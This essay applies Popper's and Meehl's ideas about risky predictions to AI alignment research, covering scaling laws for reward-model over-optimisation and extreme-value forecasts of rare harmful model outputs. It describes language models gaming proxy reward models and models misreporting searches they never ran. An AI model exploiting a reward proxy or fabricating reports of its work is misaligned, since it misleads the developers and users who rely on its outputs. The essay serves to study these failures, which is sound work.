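# Which claims in AI alignment research make risky, numerical predictions

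## What makes a prediction risky, and Meehl's case against weak tests

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, and how they might fail to. Some of it consists of experiments in which researchers change something about a system they have trained and measure how its behaviour changes. Some of it is argument about systems that do not exist yet. People in the field disagree about basic matters, including how likely advanced systems are to act against human interests and whether present methods would prevent it. Evidence ought to narrow these disagreements, but how far it can depends on what each side predicts, because some predictions will come true whether or not the theory behind them is right.

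Most of the experiments concern large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and "model size" usually means the number of parameters. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Safety training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment researchers often predict what one of these steps will do. They might predict, for instance, that a flaw will shrink with safety training or grow with model size. Such predictions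 give only a direction, so they are far harder to get wrong than a prediction that the flaw will fall from 20% of answers to between 4% and 6%.

### A test the theory could have failed

The philosopher Karl Popper considered it a merit in a prediction that it could easily turn out wrong. In his lecture *Science*, Popper (1962) recalled that followers of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919 saw confirmation of their theories everywhere. He once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem particularly Adlerian. Adler confidently explained it without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper objected that Adler could have explained any case, and that a theory compatible with anything a person could do isn't supported by what people actually do. For example, suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the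 child. A Freudian can explain the first man's behavior by repression and the second's by sublimation, while an Adlerian can say that each man needed to prove that he dared.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly displaced outwards. Arthur Eddington's expedition tested this in 1919 by comparing photographs of the stars taken during an eclipse with photographs of the same stars taken at night. If the displacement had been missing, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if, without the theory, we would have expected a result incompatible with the theory. Both sides must also agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

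Popper adds in a footnote that about half of Einstein's effect also follows from classical physics, if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. Both theories would then predict a shift in the same direction, so a test had to measure the size of the shift to tell them apart.

Popper also held that science can do without inductive reasoning and needs only conjecture and refutation. Norton objects in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that successful science does not work this way. When sceptics attacked evolutionary theory and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defended them with sustained inductive arguments from the evidence. Norton also finds no special attachment to falsification in Einstein's own practice. This is a good objection to Popper's philosophy of science as a whole, but people who reject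 his view of induction still have their own reasons to value risky predictions.

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), the psychologist Paul Meehl observed that Popper, the Bayesians (who treat belief as a matter of probabilities) and chemists who have read no philosophy all agree that a successful prediction supports a theory more when it was unlikely to succeed by chance. He illustrated this with an imaginary "Meehl's theory of climate". If the theory correctly predicts that it will rain some time next April, nobody is impressed. Nor should anyone be impressed if it correctly predicts more rain in April than in May, even with an excellent statistical test to back it up. If it predicts rain on 7 of April's 30 days and exactly 7 turn out wet, one might take notice but still suspect luck. Correctly naming the 7 days is much more impressive, because there are 2,035,800 ways to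 pick 7 days out of 30 and a blind guess has almost no chance. If the theory also predicts the amounts, such as 1.7 inches on the 4th and 2.3 inches on the 9th, and all are correct within a reasonable tolerance, it must have got something right, even if it is not literally true.

### Why theories in soft psychology fade away

Meehl thought that the "soft" parts of psychology, such as clinical, social and personality psychology, were testing their theories with predictions as weak as "it will rain more in April than in May". As a result, he thought, their theories tended to follow the same course. A new theory arouses enthusiasm and people apply it to everything. Then come negative results, findings that nobody can repeat and ad hoc excuses, and eventually researchers move on without having refuted the theory or built on it.

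One of Meehl's examples is "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s. The papers were meant to explain why groups take bigger risks, but together they cast doubt on whether groups do so at all. Cartwright wrote that the original problem remained unsolved after ten years of work.

Meehl partly blamed the standard statistical method, the significance test. It starts from a null hypothesis, which in these fields is usually that two groups do not differ at all or that two quantities are unrelated. If data like those observed would be very improbable under that hypothesis, the researcher rejects it and reports a "significant" result, which journals mark with asterisks.

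But the null hypothesis is almost always false. Anything worth measuring about people depends on many causes, so two groups would have exactly the same average only if they matched on every cause or their differences cancelled perfectly. *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) reports supporting data from Meehl and David Lykken's analysis of more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They used 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91% of all possible pairs showed a statistically significant association. No theory had predicted these associations. With enough subjects and decent measures, a significant result is close to guaranteed, so it gives a theory little support.

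Meehl noted two limits to his argument. It is somewhat weaker for true experiments, in which the researcher assigns people to groups at random, though he thought it still held there. It also matters little when the theory adds hardly anything to the statistical claim. A farmer who wants to know whether potash raises the corn yield can compare plots with and without it, and a significant difference is nearly enough to answer the question. A psychological theory goes far beyond the claim that one group will outscore another, and many rival theories would predict the same difference.

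Meehl did not think that bad statistics explained everything. The 1978 paper lists 20 difficulties that belong to the subject itself, which Meehl claimed to have thought up in ten minutes. There are too many variables, and they interact. Behaviour changes other people's behaviour, which feeds back. Small accidents early in a life can have large consequences later. Researchers cannot define their central concepts strictly, and ethics forbids some of the most informative experiments. One difficulty has a name of Meehl's own coinage, "stochastologicals", for relationships that hold only as statistical tendencies and shift with the setting. Imagine that some test score correlates 0.50 with social class among schoolchildren in Duluth, as a theory predicted, and 0.34 among another group of students in Tucson. Is that a failure to replicate? Without a theory of how much the correlation should change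 between the two places, Meehl thought, a psychologist can only shrug. (Whether too few risky tests explain the slow agreement among alignment researchers, or whether their subject has difficulties of this kind, is a question that needs cases first.)

### The paradox of better measurement

In his 1967 paper, Meehl argued that better experiments make tests harder for theories to pass in physics but, surprisingly, easier in psychology.

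Suppose a psychological theory is paired at random with an experiment that has no connection to it, and the theory "predicts" that the first group will score higher than the second. Since some difference between the groups nearly always exists, the prediction has the right direction half the time. If the experiment is crude and detects only 40% of the differences that exist, the theory passes about 20% of its tests. With perfect measurement, it passes 50%. Better instruments therefore make a theory with no merit more likely to receive statistically significant support.

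A physical theory might predict a particular value on a scale of 100 units. If the instruments are accurate to within 10 units either way, a value picked at random has roughly a 20% chance of agreeing with the measurement. If they are accurate to within 1 unit, the chance drops to about 2%, so better measurement makes a worthless theory less likely to pass the test.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) writes in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* that physicists test models they believe in, and enough data will eventually show that such a model is wrong, so they have to replace it with a better one. By contrast, a psychologist who rejects a null hypothesis has refuted a model that nobody believed. Meehl makes this point in italics in his opening paragraph, but Gelman says he had read the paper many times without noticing it.

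### Risk as a ratio

A likelihood ratio puts a number on all this:

P(result if the theory is true) / P(result if the theory is false)

The odds a reader should give the theory after the test are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. A result with a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. The table compares two predictions from the same imaginary theory, one of a direction and one of a narrow range, for a reader who starts out thinking the theory is as likely to be true as false.

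| | "The effect is positive" | "The effect lies in this narrow band" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the theory is true | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Chance of success if the theory is false | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio after a success | 1.9 | 14 |
| Probability of the theory after a success | 66% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio after a failure | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Probability of the theory after a failure | 9% | 24% |

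The 0.5 comes from Meehl's urn example, where success is a coin toss. The 0.05 is based on the assumption that the band covers a twentieth of the outcomes that looked equally plausible without the theory. If the theory is true, the narrower prediction is about a quarter less likely to succeed (0.7 against 0.95), because small errors of detail are enough to miss the band, but its ratio is about seven times as large.

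It also shows why better data cannot make a purely directional prediction a strong test. If a false theory gets the direction right half the time, the ratio cannot exceed 2, because no theory can succeed with a probability above 1. If the theory predicts a narrow band instead, the ratio can keep growing as the band shrinks, provided that the results keep falling inside it.

The bottom rows are less intuitive. Failing the easy test does more damage than failing the hard one, since a true theory should almost never get the direction wrong. Meehl complained in 1978 about reviewers who count noses: seven significant results for the theory, three against, so the theory is doing fairly well. Put the table's figures in. Seven successes multiply the odds by about 89, three failures divide them by 1,000, and the theory ends up roughly eleven times less credible than it began. (This treats the ten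 tests as independent and takes the 0.95 seriously, which an experiment with a small sample would not deserve.)

The denominator is the weak part of the calculation. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, defines theoretical risk as the probability of the result "absent theory", which ought to be small. Someone has to judge that probability, and the judgement depends on what everybody else expected. A forecast to three decimal places carries little risk if anyone could have produced it by extending last year's curve. Risky predictions are usually narrow, but the risk comes from how surprising the result would be without the theory. A prediction with no number in it can therefore be a respectable test. If well-informed people give an effect only a 10% chance of being positive, a theory that predicts "positive" and succeeds 95% of the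 time when true has a ratio of 9.5.

### Who takes the blame for a failure

A failed prediction usually counts against several claims taken together, and the theory is only one of them. Meehl writes this combination as T · A · C, where T is the theory, A is the auxiliary assumptions that lead from the theory to something observable, and C is the experimental conditions. If the predicted observation does not appear, it follows only that at least one of these is false.

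Meehl's 1990 example is a study of whether introverts and extraverts differ in their need for other people under stress. The experimenter stresses students by falsely telling them that they got an F in a mid-term exam, then measures their need for company by scoring the stories they tell in a projective test. If no difference appears, the theory may be wrong. But the good students may have disbelieved the grade and been angry, while the poor ones were used to bad grades, or the stories may not measure a need for company. If three such assumptions each have an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 51%. An honest researcher could then blame the assumptions for a failure about half the time, though someone determined to keep the theory could always do so.

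The same logic applies in physics, but the auxiliary assumptions there are better supported. A physicist can trust a cyclotron because well-tested theory about particles also explains how it works, whereas a theory about introverts gives a psychologist no reason to trust a storytelling test.

Meehl admits that this creates an awkward asymmetry. A researcher may say that a success will support the theory but a failure might be the fault of the instruments, which sounds like "heads I win, tails you lose". Meehl defends the practice for point predictions, meaning predictions of a particular number, narrow range or curve. A false theory combined with false auxiliaries could hit a precise value only if two unrelated errors happened to cancel, which would be very unlikely. The defence does not carry over to predictions of direction, because a false theory has about an even chance of getting the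 direction right.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a useful account of when it is fair to blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) describes science as a contest between research programmes. Each has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. Lakatos imagines a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. Newtonians keep the theory and propose that an unseen planet is pulling on the first. When astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing, the Newtonians propose that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet, and a satellite is sent to look for the cloud.

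The Newtonian in the story can keep making excuses forever, but each one commits him to something new and checkable, such as a planet in a stated place or a cloud with stated properties. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if its adjustments keep adding predictions of this kind and at least some of them succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away what has already happened. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, gives Edmond Halley's forecast of a comet's return, which came true after Halley's death, as an example of a progressive programme's predictions. His example of a degenerating programme is Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. When it came in Russia instead, Marxists explained the failure afterwards.

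Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) adds that a theory is worth rescuing after a failed prediction only if it has already made precise, unexpected predictions that came true, and that the repairs should leave its core unchanged. Requiring this track record seems correct, but it puts young theories at a disadvantage because they haven't had time to build one.

Lakatos was more lenient towards excuses for failed predictions, and the history of chemistry shows why. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades purifying them without reaching a whole number. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation. Early in the twentieth century Ernest Rutherford's school found that chemically identical atoms can have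 different weights, so ordinary chlorine is a mixture that no chemical method will separate. The samples had been impure, though in a sense that nobody in 1815 could have meant. Lakatos's test therefore can't give a quick verdict, but it can show whether the people making an excuse have exposed themselves to a new way of being wrong.

### Theories that can only rank

One reply to Meehl is that psychologists cannot follow his advice. *When the Numbers Do Not Add Up* (2021) argues that psychological theories tend to be verbal, and that a verbal theory permits at best an ordinal prediction, such as that one group will score higher than another. Reporting effect sizes instead of significance would not help. Physics has an undisputed set of observations in space and time to work from, but psychology has no equivalent, so the size of a psychological effect depends on the research design that produced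 it. The paper concludes that effect sizes have no bearing on whether a theory is near the truth.

Gelman shares some of this doubt. He thinks physics-like models of people and societies are gross oversimplifications, and that researchers would do better to build the best model they can, expect it to fail and keep improving it.

The reply is right that a precise number means little when nobody can explain why it should be that number and not another, but a theory can make risky predictions without precise numbers. Meehl had already recommended that theories too weak to yield numbers predict the rank order of several results, the shape of a curve, or how many peaks it will have and which will be highest. Five conditions can fall in 120 different orders, so a blind guess at the order would be right less than 1% of the time. A verbal theory that predicts only "more" could usually have made a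 riskier prediction.

The point about research design is harder to answer. If an effect's size depends partly on the set-up, a successful numerical prediction may show only that the researcher knows that set-up well. The remedy is to test the prediction in a different set-up and, if the number should change, to predict by how much.

### Five questions to put to a prediction

For any particular claim, these arguments come down to five questions.

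1. Was the prediction fixed before the data? An advance prediction is one that its authors settled before anyone had seen the results that test it. The best evidence is preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses, measures and pass marks. A curve fitted to results already in hand may describe them beautifully, but it has not yet risked anything.

2. How narrow was it? The comparison is with what informed people would have expected without the theory. A wide range can be risky if everyone else was looking elsewhere, and an exact figure can be safe.

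3. What would have been a failure? Popper wanted this agreed beforehand. It matters most where the auxiliary assumptions are shaky, because an author who has named no failing result can always find an assumption to blame.

4. Did it hold outside its first setting? For a model this might mean another size, another developer's training method or another way of measuring the same behaviour. A prediction that works only where its authors developed it may owe more to the set-up than to the theory.

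5. Did anyone change their mind? Theories fade away when results pile up and nobody's view moves. A result that left everyone where they started may have been a weak test, or it may have been a strong one that people explained away, and what they said afterwards usually shows which.

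## How far a reward model can be optimised before results get worse

Reinforcement learning needs scores for a huge number of answers, and paying people to give them all would cost too much. Developers instead ask human raters to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer the raters will prefer. They use its score in place of human judgement, either to train the language model or to pick the best of several answers. At first the answers usually improve. But if developers optimise for the score hard enough, the language model starts to produce answers that the reward model rates highly and people would not. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means optimising a stand-in measure so far that the quantity it stands for gets worse.

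Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The law implies that optimising a reward model will make it a worse measure, but not at what point results will start to decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) proposed a curve whose peak can be calculated, and tested part of it on data they collected afterwards.

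### A model in the place of people

Fitting such a curve takes far more human judgements than the researchers could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and defined its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

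Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and the researcher keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy supplies the scores that train the language model. In both cases, they used the gold model to check whether the answers really got better.

One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a muddled answer about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

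### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how hard they had optimised using KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 1 nat, the new answers are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the original model.

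They wrote their formulas in terms of d = √KL. R is the average gold score, with the original model's average set to zero:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

For both methods, α determines the early gains and β the losses that eventually overtake them. The values of α and β differ between the methods and also depend on the proxy reward model.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times that distance.

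For best-of-n with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats. The table shows what the formula implies for different numbers of answers.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

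For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, where d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for a given improvement. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing how hard two different methods have optimised, though it gives clean curves for each method.

### The test beyond 1,000 answers

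The KL of best-of-n needs no measuring, because it depends only on n. Rank all the answers that the model might give by their proxy score, and let u be the share that rank below a particular answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n lies below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log u). For the winning answer that last average is −1/n, which gives

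KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation assumes that answers never tie. A model that often repeats itself moves less far than the expression gives, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as an upper bound.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They estimated α and β using only the results below 6 nats and extended the curves over the new range. They report that the predictions were accurate, and correctly call this "a true advance prediction".

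The prediction was risky because the formula's two adjustable numbers were already fixed, so it could easily have been wrong. In the invented example, the formula gives a score of 0.66 at n = 60,000, while someone who expected the score to level off after n = 1,000 would have forecast 0.95. Goodhart's law is compatible with either result.

However, the extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in answers suggests, because that increase raised d, the variable in the formula, by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. Smooth curves often still fit when extended that far. Gao and colleagues also judged the match from plots. They published no number for the size of the errors and had not said beforehand how large an error would count against the formula.

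The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* again fits the early part of each curve and extends it to higher KL, but the researchers had chosen this formula partly for its performance on the later data, so those data are not an independent test. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very light optimisation. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but the researchers rejected that version because it extrapolated much worse.

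### What did not fit

The formulas describe gold scores, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for proxy scores. The proxy scores looked nearly proportional to d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n results badly, and the fits predicted scores that were too low when extended to higher KL. This matters in practice because the proxy score is the one a developer can see.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also left out two reward models. Both had fewer than 3 million parameters, predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance, and were off the trend. Excluding them is reasonable because they had learned almost nothing, but the formulas did not predict their own failure at about that size. For the remaining models, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, although in reinforcement learning a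 single value of α fit all sizes.

Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave better gold scores, but α and β did not change in a clear pattern as the amount of data increased.

Gao and colleagues thought that a larger language model might exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for their models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They compared only two sizes, and in a later experiment larger models did peak sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against reward models that reason in words before choosing between two stories. The 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at around training step 130, the 4-billion one at around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run,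 at about step 460. Because they counted training steps rather than measuring KL, their results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, but they weaken the case for a general rule that the peak is independent of model size.

### Fitting the curve to other methods

Other researchers soon fitted the same curves to their own results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). These methods have no separate proxy to exploit, so it was not obvious that they would over-optimise.

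Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods and seven strengths of KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the summaries were better than human-written ones. This win rate generally rose and then fell as KL grew, although the largest model showed little or no decline under one of the methods. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

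Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these win rates. It had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about the same error as a quadratic in √KL, which is the form of Gao's best-of-n formula. The data therefore could not be used to choose between Gao's two formulas. Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the curve after they had the results, so the results give little support to the particular formula. They give some support to the general pattern, because win rates might not have risen and then fallen in this setting. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also fits the curve to finished results, in this case win rates from a gold reward model.

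### Why the true score falls at all

If a proxy score is the true score plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for errors that raise the score. On average, the true score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. If the true score and the error have equal variance, it rises half as fast. Gao and colleagues pointed out that the fall in their gold scores must therefore have another cause. They suggested that optimisation leads to unusual answers, on which the proxy is no longer reliable. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would still score longer answers higher after extra length had stopped helping.

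Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied whether a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, can keep results from getting worse, and proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on how common extreme errors are. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

Suppose, for example, that the proxy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so only one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A language model that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from the original model. If it gives answers with errors above a million one time in a million, the average rises by the same 1.5 and the divergence is below 0.0001 nats. The divergence can be made arbitrarily small in this way, so a KL penalty cannot rule out a model that gets an enormous reward while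 its answers are no better than before. If the error were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.013 nats could raise its average by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without bound.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random text, the shape of Starling's distribution was ambiguous, while a smaller model's scores looked normal. They also searched for text that Starling would score extremely highly. A chat model that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from its original behaviour and gained less than 0.03 in reward.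 So the tails seem to be light, at least in these two models and within the reach of the search.

Light tails and independence together imply that over-optimisation should not happen, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that are not independent of quality. For example, if only mediocre answers have noisy scores, the very highest scores will belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. They add in a footnote that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have them even though open ones do not.

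In Meehl's terms, they have kept the theory and given up an auxiliary assumption. This is fair by Lakatos's standard if it leads to something new that can be checked, and it does, because researchers can use a gold model to measure how errors vary with quality. But the theorems only give conditions under which a collapse is possible. They don't predict a curve or the height and position of its peak.

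### How much the labels can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the dependence on data that Gao and colleagues had left untidy. They derived a formula before testing it. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL, the achievable gain should grow roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes that the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of m such draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't reliably identify an answer better than the best of those, however hard one optimises. A model that moves K nats can also gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies. The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log M, because a smaller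 K wastes information in the labels and a larger K risks over-optimising.

A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them, optimised each with up to 8,192 answers per question, and recorded its highest gold score. A line in √log M accounted for 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, it accounted for about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted much worse, accounting for 80% and 57% of the variation respectively for the smallest proxy without noise.

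These percentages make the theory look slightly better supported than it is. Few people would have expected the peak to grow in proportion to M. The more serious alternative is log M without the square root, which reached 99.0%, against 99.2% with it. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in the middle by only about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies without noise, but not for the smallest one.

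The shape was a real prediction, because it was derived from an argument that did not use these data. The height and slope of the line were fitted afterwards. The prediction held even though the theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, and these visibly were not. The theory explains the rise in Gao's curves and the point after which further optimisation cannot help. It sets an upper limit on the gain but does not predict how fast the true score falls when a developer optimises past the peak.

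### When people supply the true score

In all these experiments, a "gold" reward model supplied the true score. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation, because the gold model's scores may not match what people want, and optimisation can exploit that mismatch too. Reward models may also share mistakes that people do not make, in which case a proxy would look safer to optimise when a gold model scored the results than when a person did.

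The choice of gold standard can matter a lot. In the story-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues found that reward models which gave only a verdict usually trained better writers than those which reasoned first, as judged by a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes. When they gave pairs of stories to a different model, in only 42 of 80 pairs did it choose the story by the writer that the gold model had rated higher. Label noise matters too. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used language models to simulate human raters, best-of-n showed no over-optimisation when the labels were consistent. Of the rates of label flipping tested, only those of 25% or more produced it. Gao and colleagues had found over-optimisation with perfectly consistent labels.

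Human ratings do show the rise and fall. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people judged that a language model had improved after 79 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning and had become much worse by step 158, while its proxy score kept rising. A few points from one run confirm this pattern, but many different hump-shaped curves would fit them.

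*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, October 2026) comes closest to a numerical test with people. It derives a formula for the gain in human ratings under light optimisation, A√KL + B·KL. This is the best-of-n formula with A = α and B = −β, but Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the curve, while Choi, Nam and Lee calculate A and B in advance from how human ratings vary with the proxy score. They estimated both from 30% of a set of rated texts and predicted the gain on the other 70%. For summaries, the average error was 0.017 against an average gain of 0.215. For translations it was 0.085 against 0.852, and for stories 0.015 against 0.333.

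These are good advance predictions about human judgement, but they stop at a KL of 0.10 nats. Choosing the better of two answers already reaches 0.19 nats, and the peak in the invented example is at 4 nats, forty times as far as the predictions go. The formula also has to hold near zero, because almost any smooth curve looks like a straight line with a slight bend over a short enough stretch. Choi and colleagues say that a negative B indicates slowing gains and does not predict a later decline. They also reweighted existing texts rather than training a language model on the human ratings.

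A more realistic training run might never reach the decline. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, fixed their hypotheses and decision rules before each experiment and averaged the scores of two gold models. With a KL penalty, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, though by the end between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. This does not refute the reinforcement learning formula, because Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty acts like stopping early, and a run that stops near the peak cannot test the predicted decline.

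The formula also makes a bolder prediction, which the paper does not test. Suppose developers split a run into k equal rounds, collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in the rounds add up to d, the final gold score should rise by β·d·log k. In the reinforcement learning example above, using two rounds instead of one would raise it from 1.79 to about 3.03. A test with human raters would need both runs, with enough ratings to track each one past its peak gold score. α, β and an acceptable error would have to be set before the rating began.

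## Forecasts of how often a released model will misbehave

The over-optimisation formulas describe averages over many questions. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know how often it will do things it should almost never do, such as explain how to make a nerve agent or report the results of a search it never ran. Forecasts of these rates are unusually easy to check, because the developer can count the actual cases within weeks of the release.

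### Extending a small test to a large deployment

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, then release it to people who send billions. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred.

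Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The probability that a query produces a given behaviour is its elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers. For one particular answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text. An ordinary test records only whether a query produced the behaviour, not how likely the behaviour was.

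The most dangerous query in a large set is usually more dangerous than the worst one in a small set. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the worst flood in a century, describes how fast this maximum grows with the size of the set. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of only three families of distribution, however the individual values are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel family applies.

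1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability cannot exceed 1, but the score can take any value, so a straight line through the scores never forecasts an impossible probability.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest represents the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth represents the top 1 in 100.
4. Fit the line log(1/n) = aψ + b to these ten points, because in a Gumbel tail the share of queries above a score falls exponentially as the score rises. Then read off the score for a larger n and convert it back to a probability.

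Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million, the highest is one in 10,000, and the eight between them fall on the line connecting the two. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds about 0.41 to the top score.

| Number of queries | Top score | Top elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
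| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If the developer sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly show no harmful answers. But the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the harmful answer 1.7% of the time, so someone who repeated that query 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting it at least once. The forecast also depends heavily on luck in the test. If the highest probability in the test had been one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the same extrapolation would have given 0.3% for the worst of 100,000 queries.

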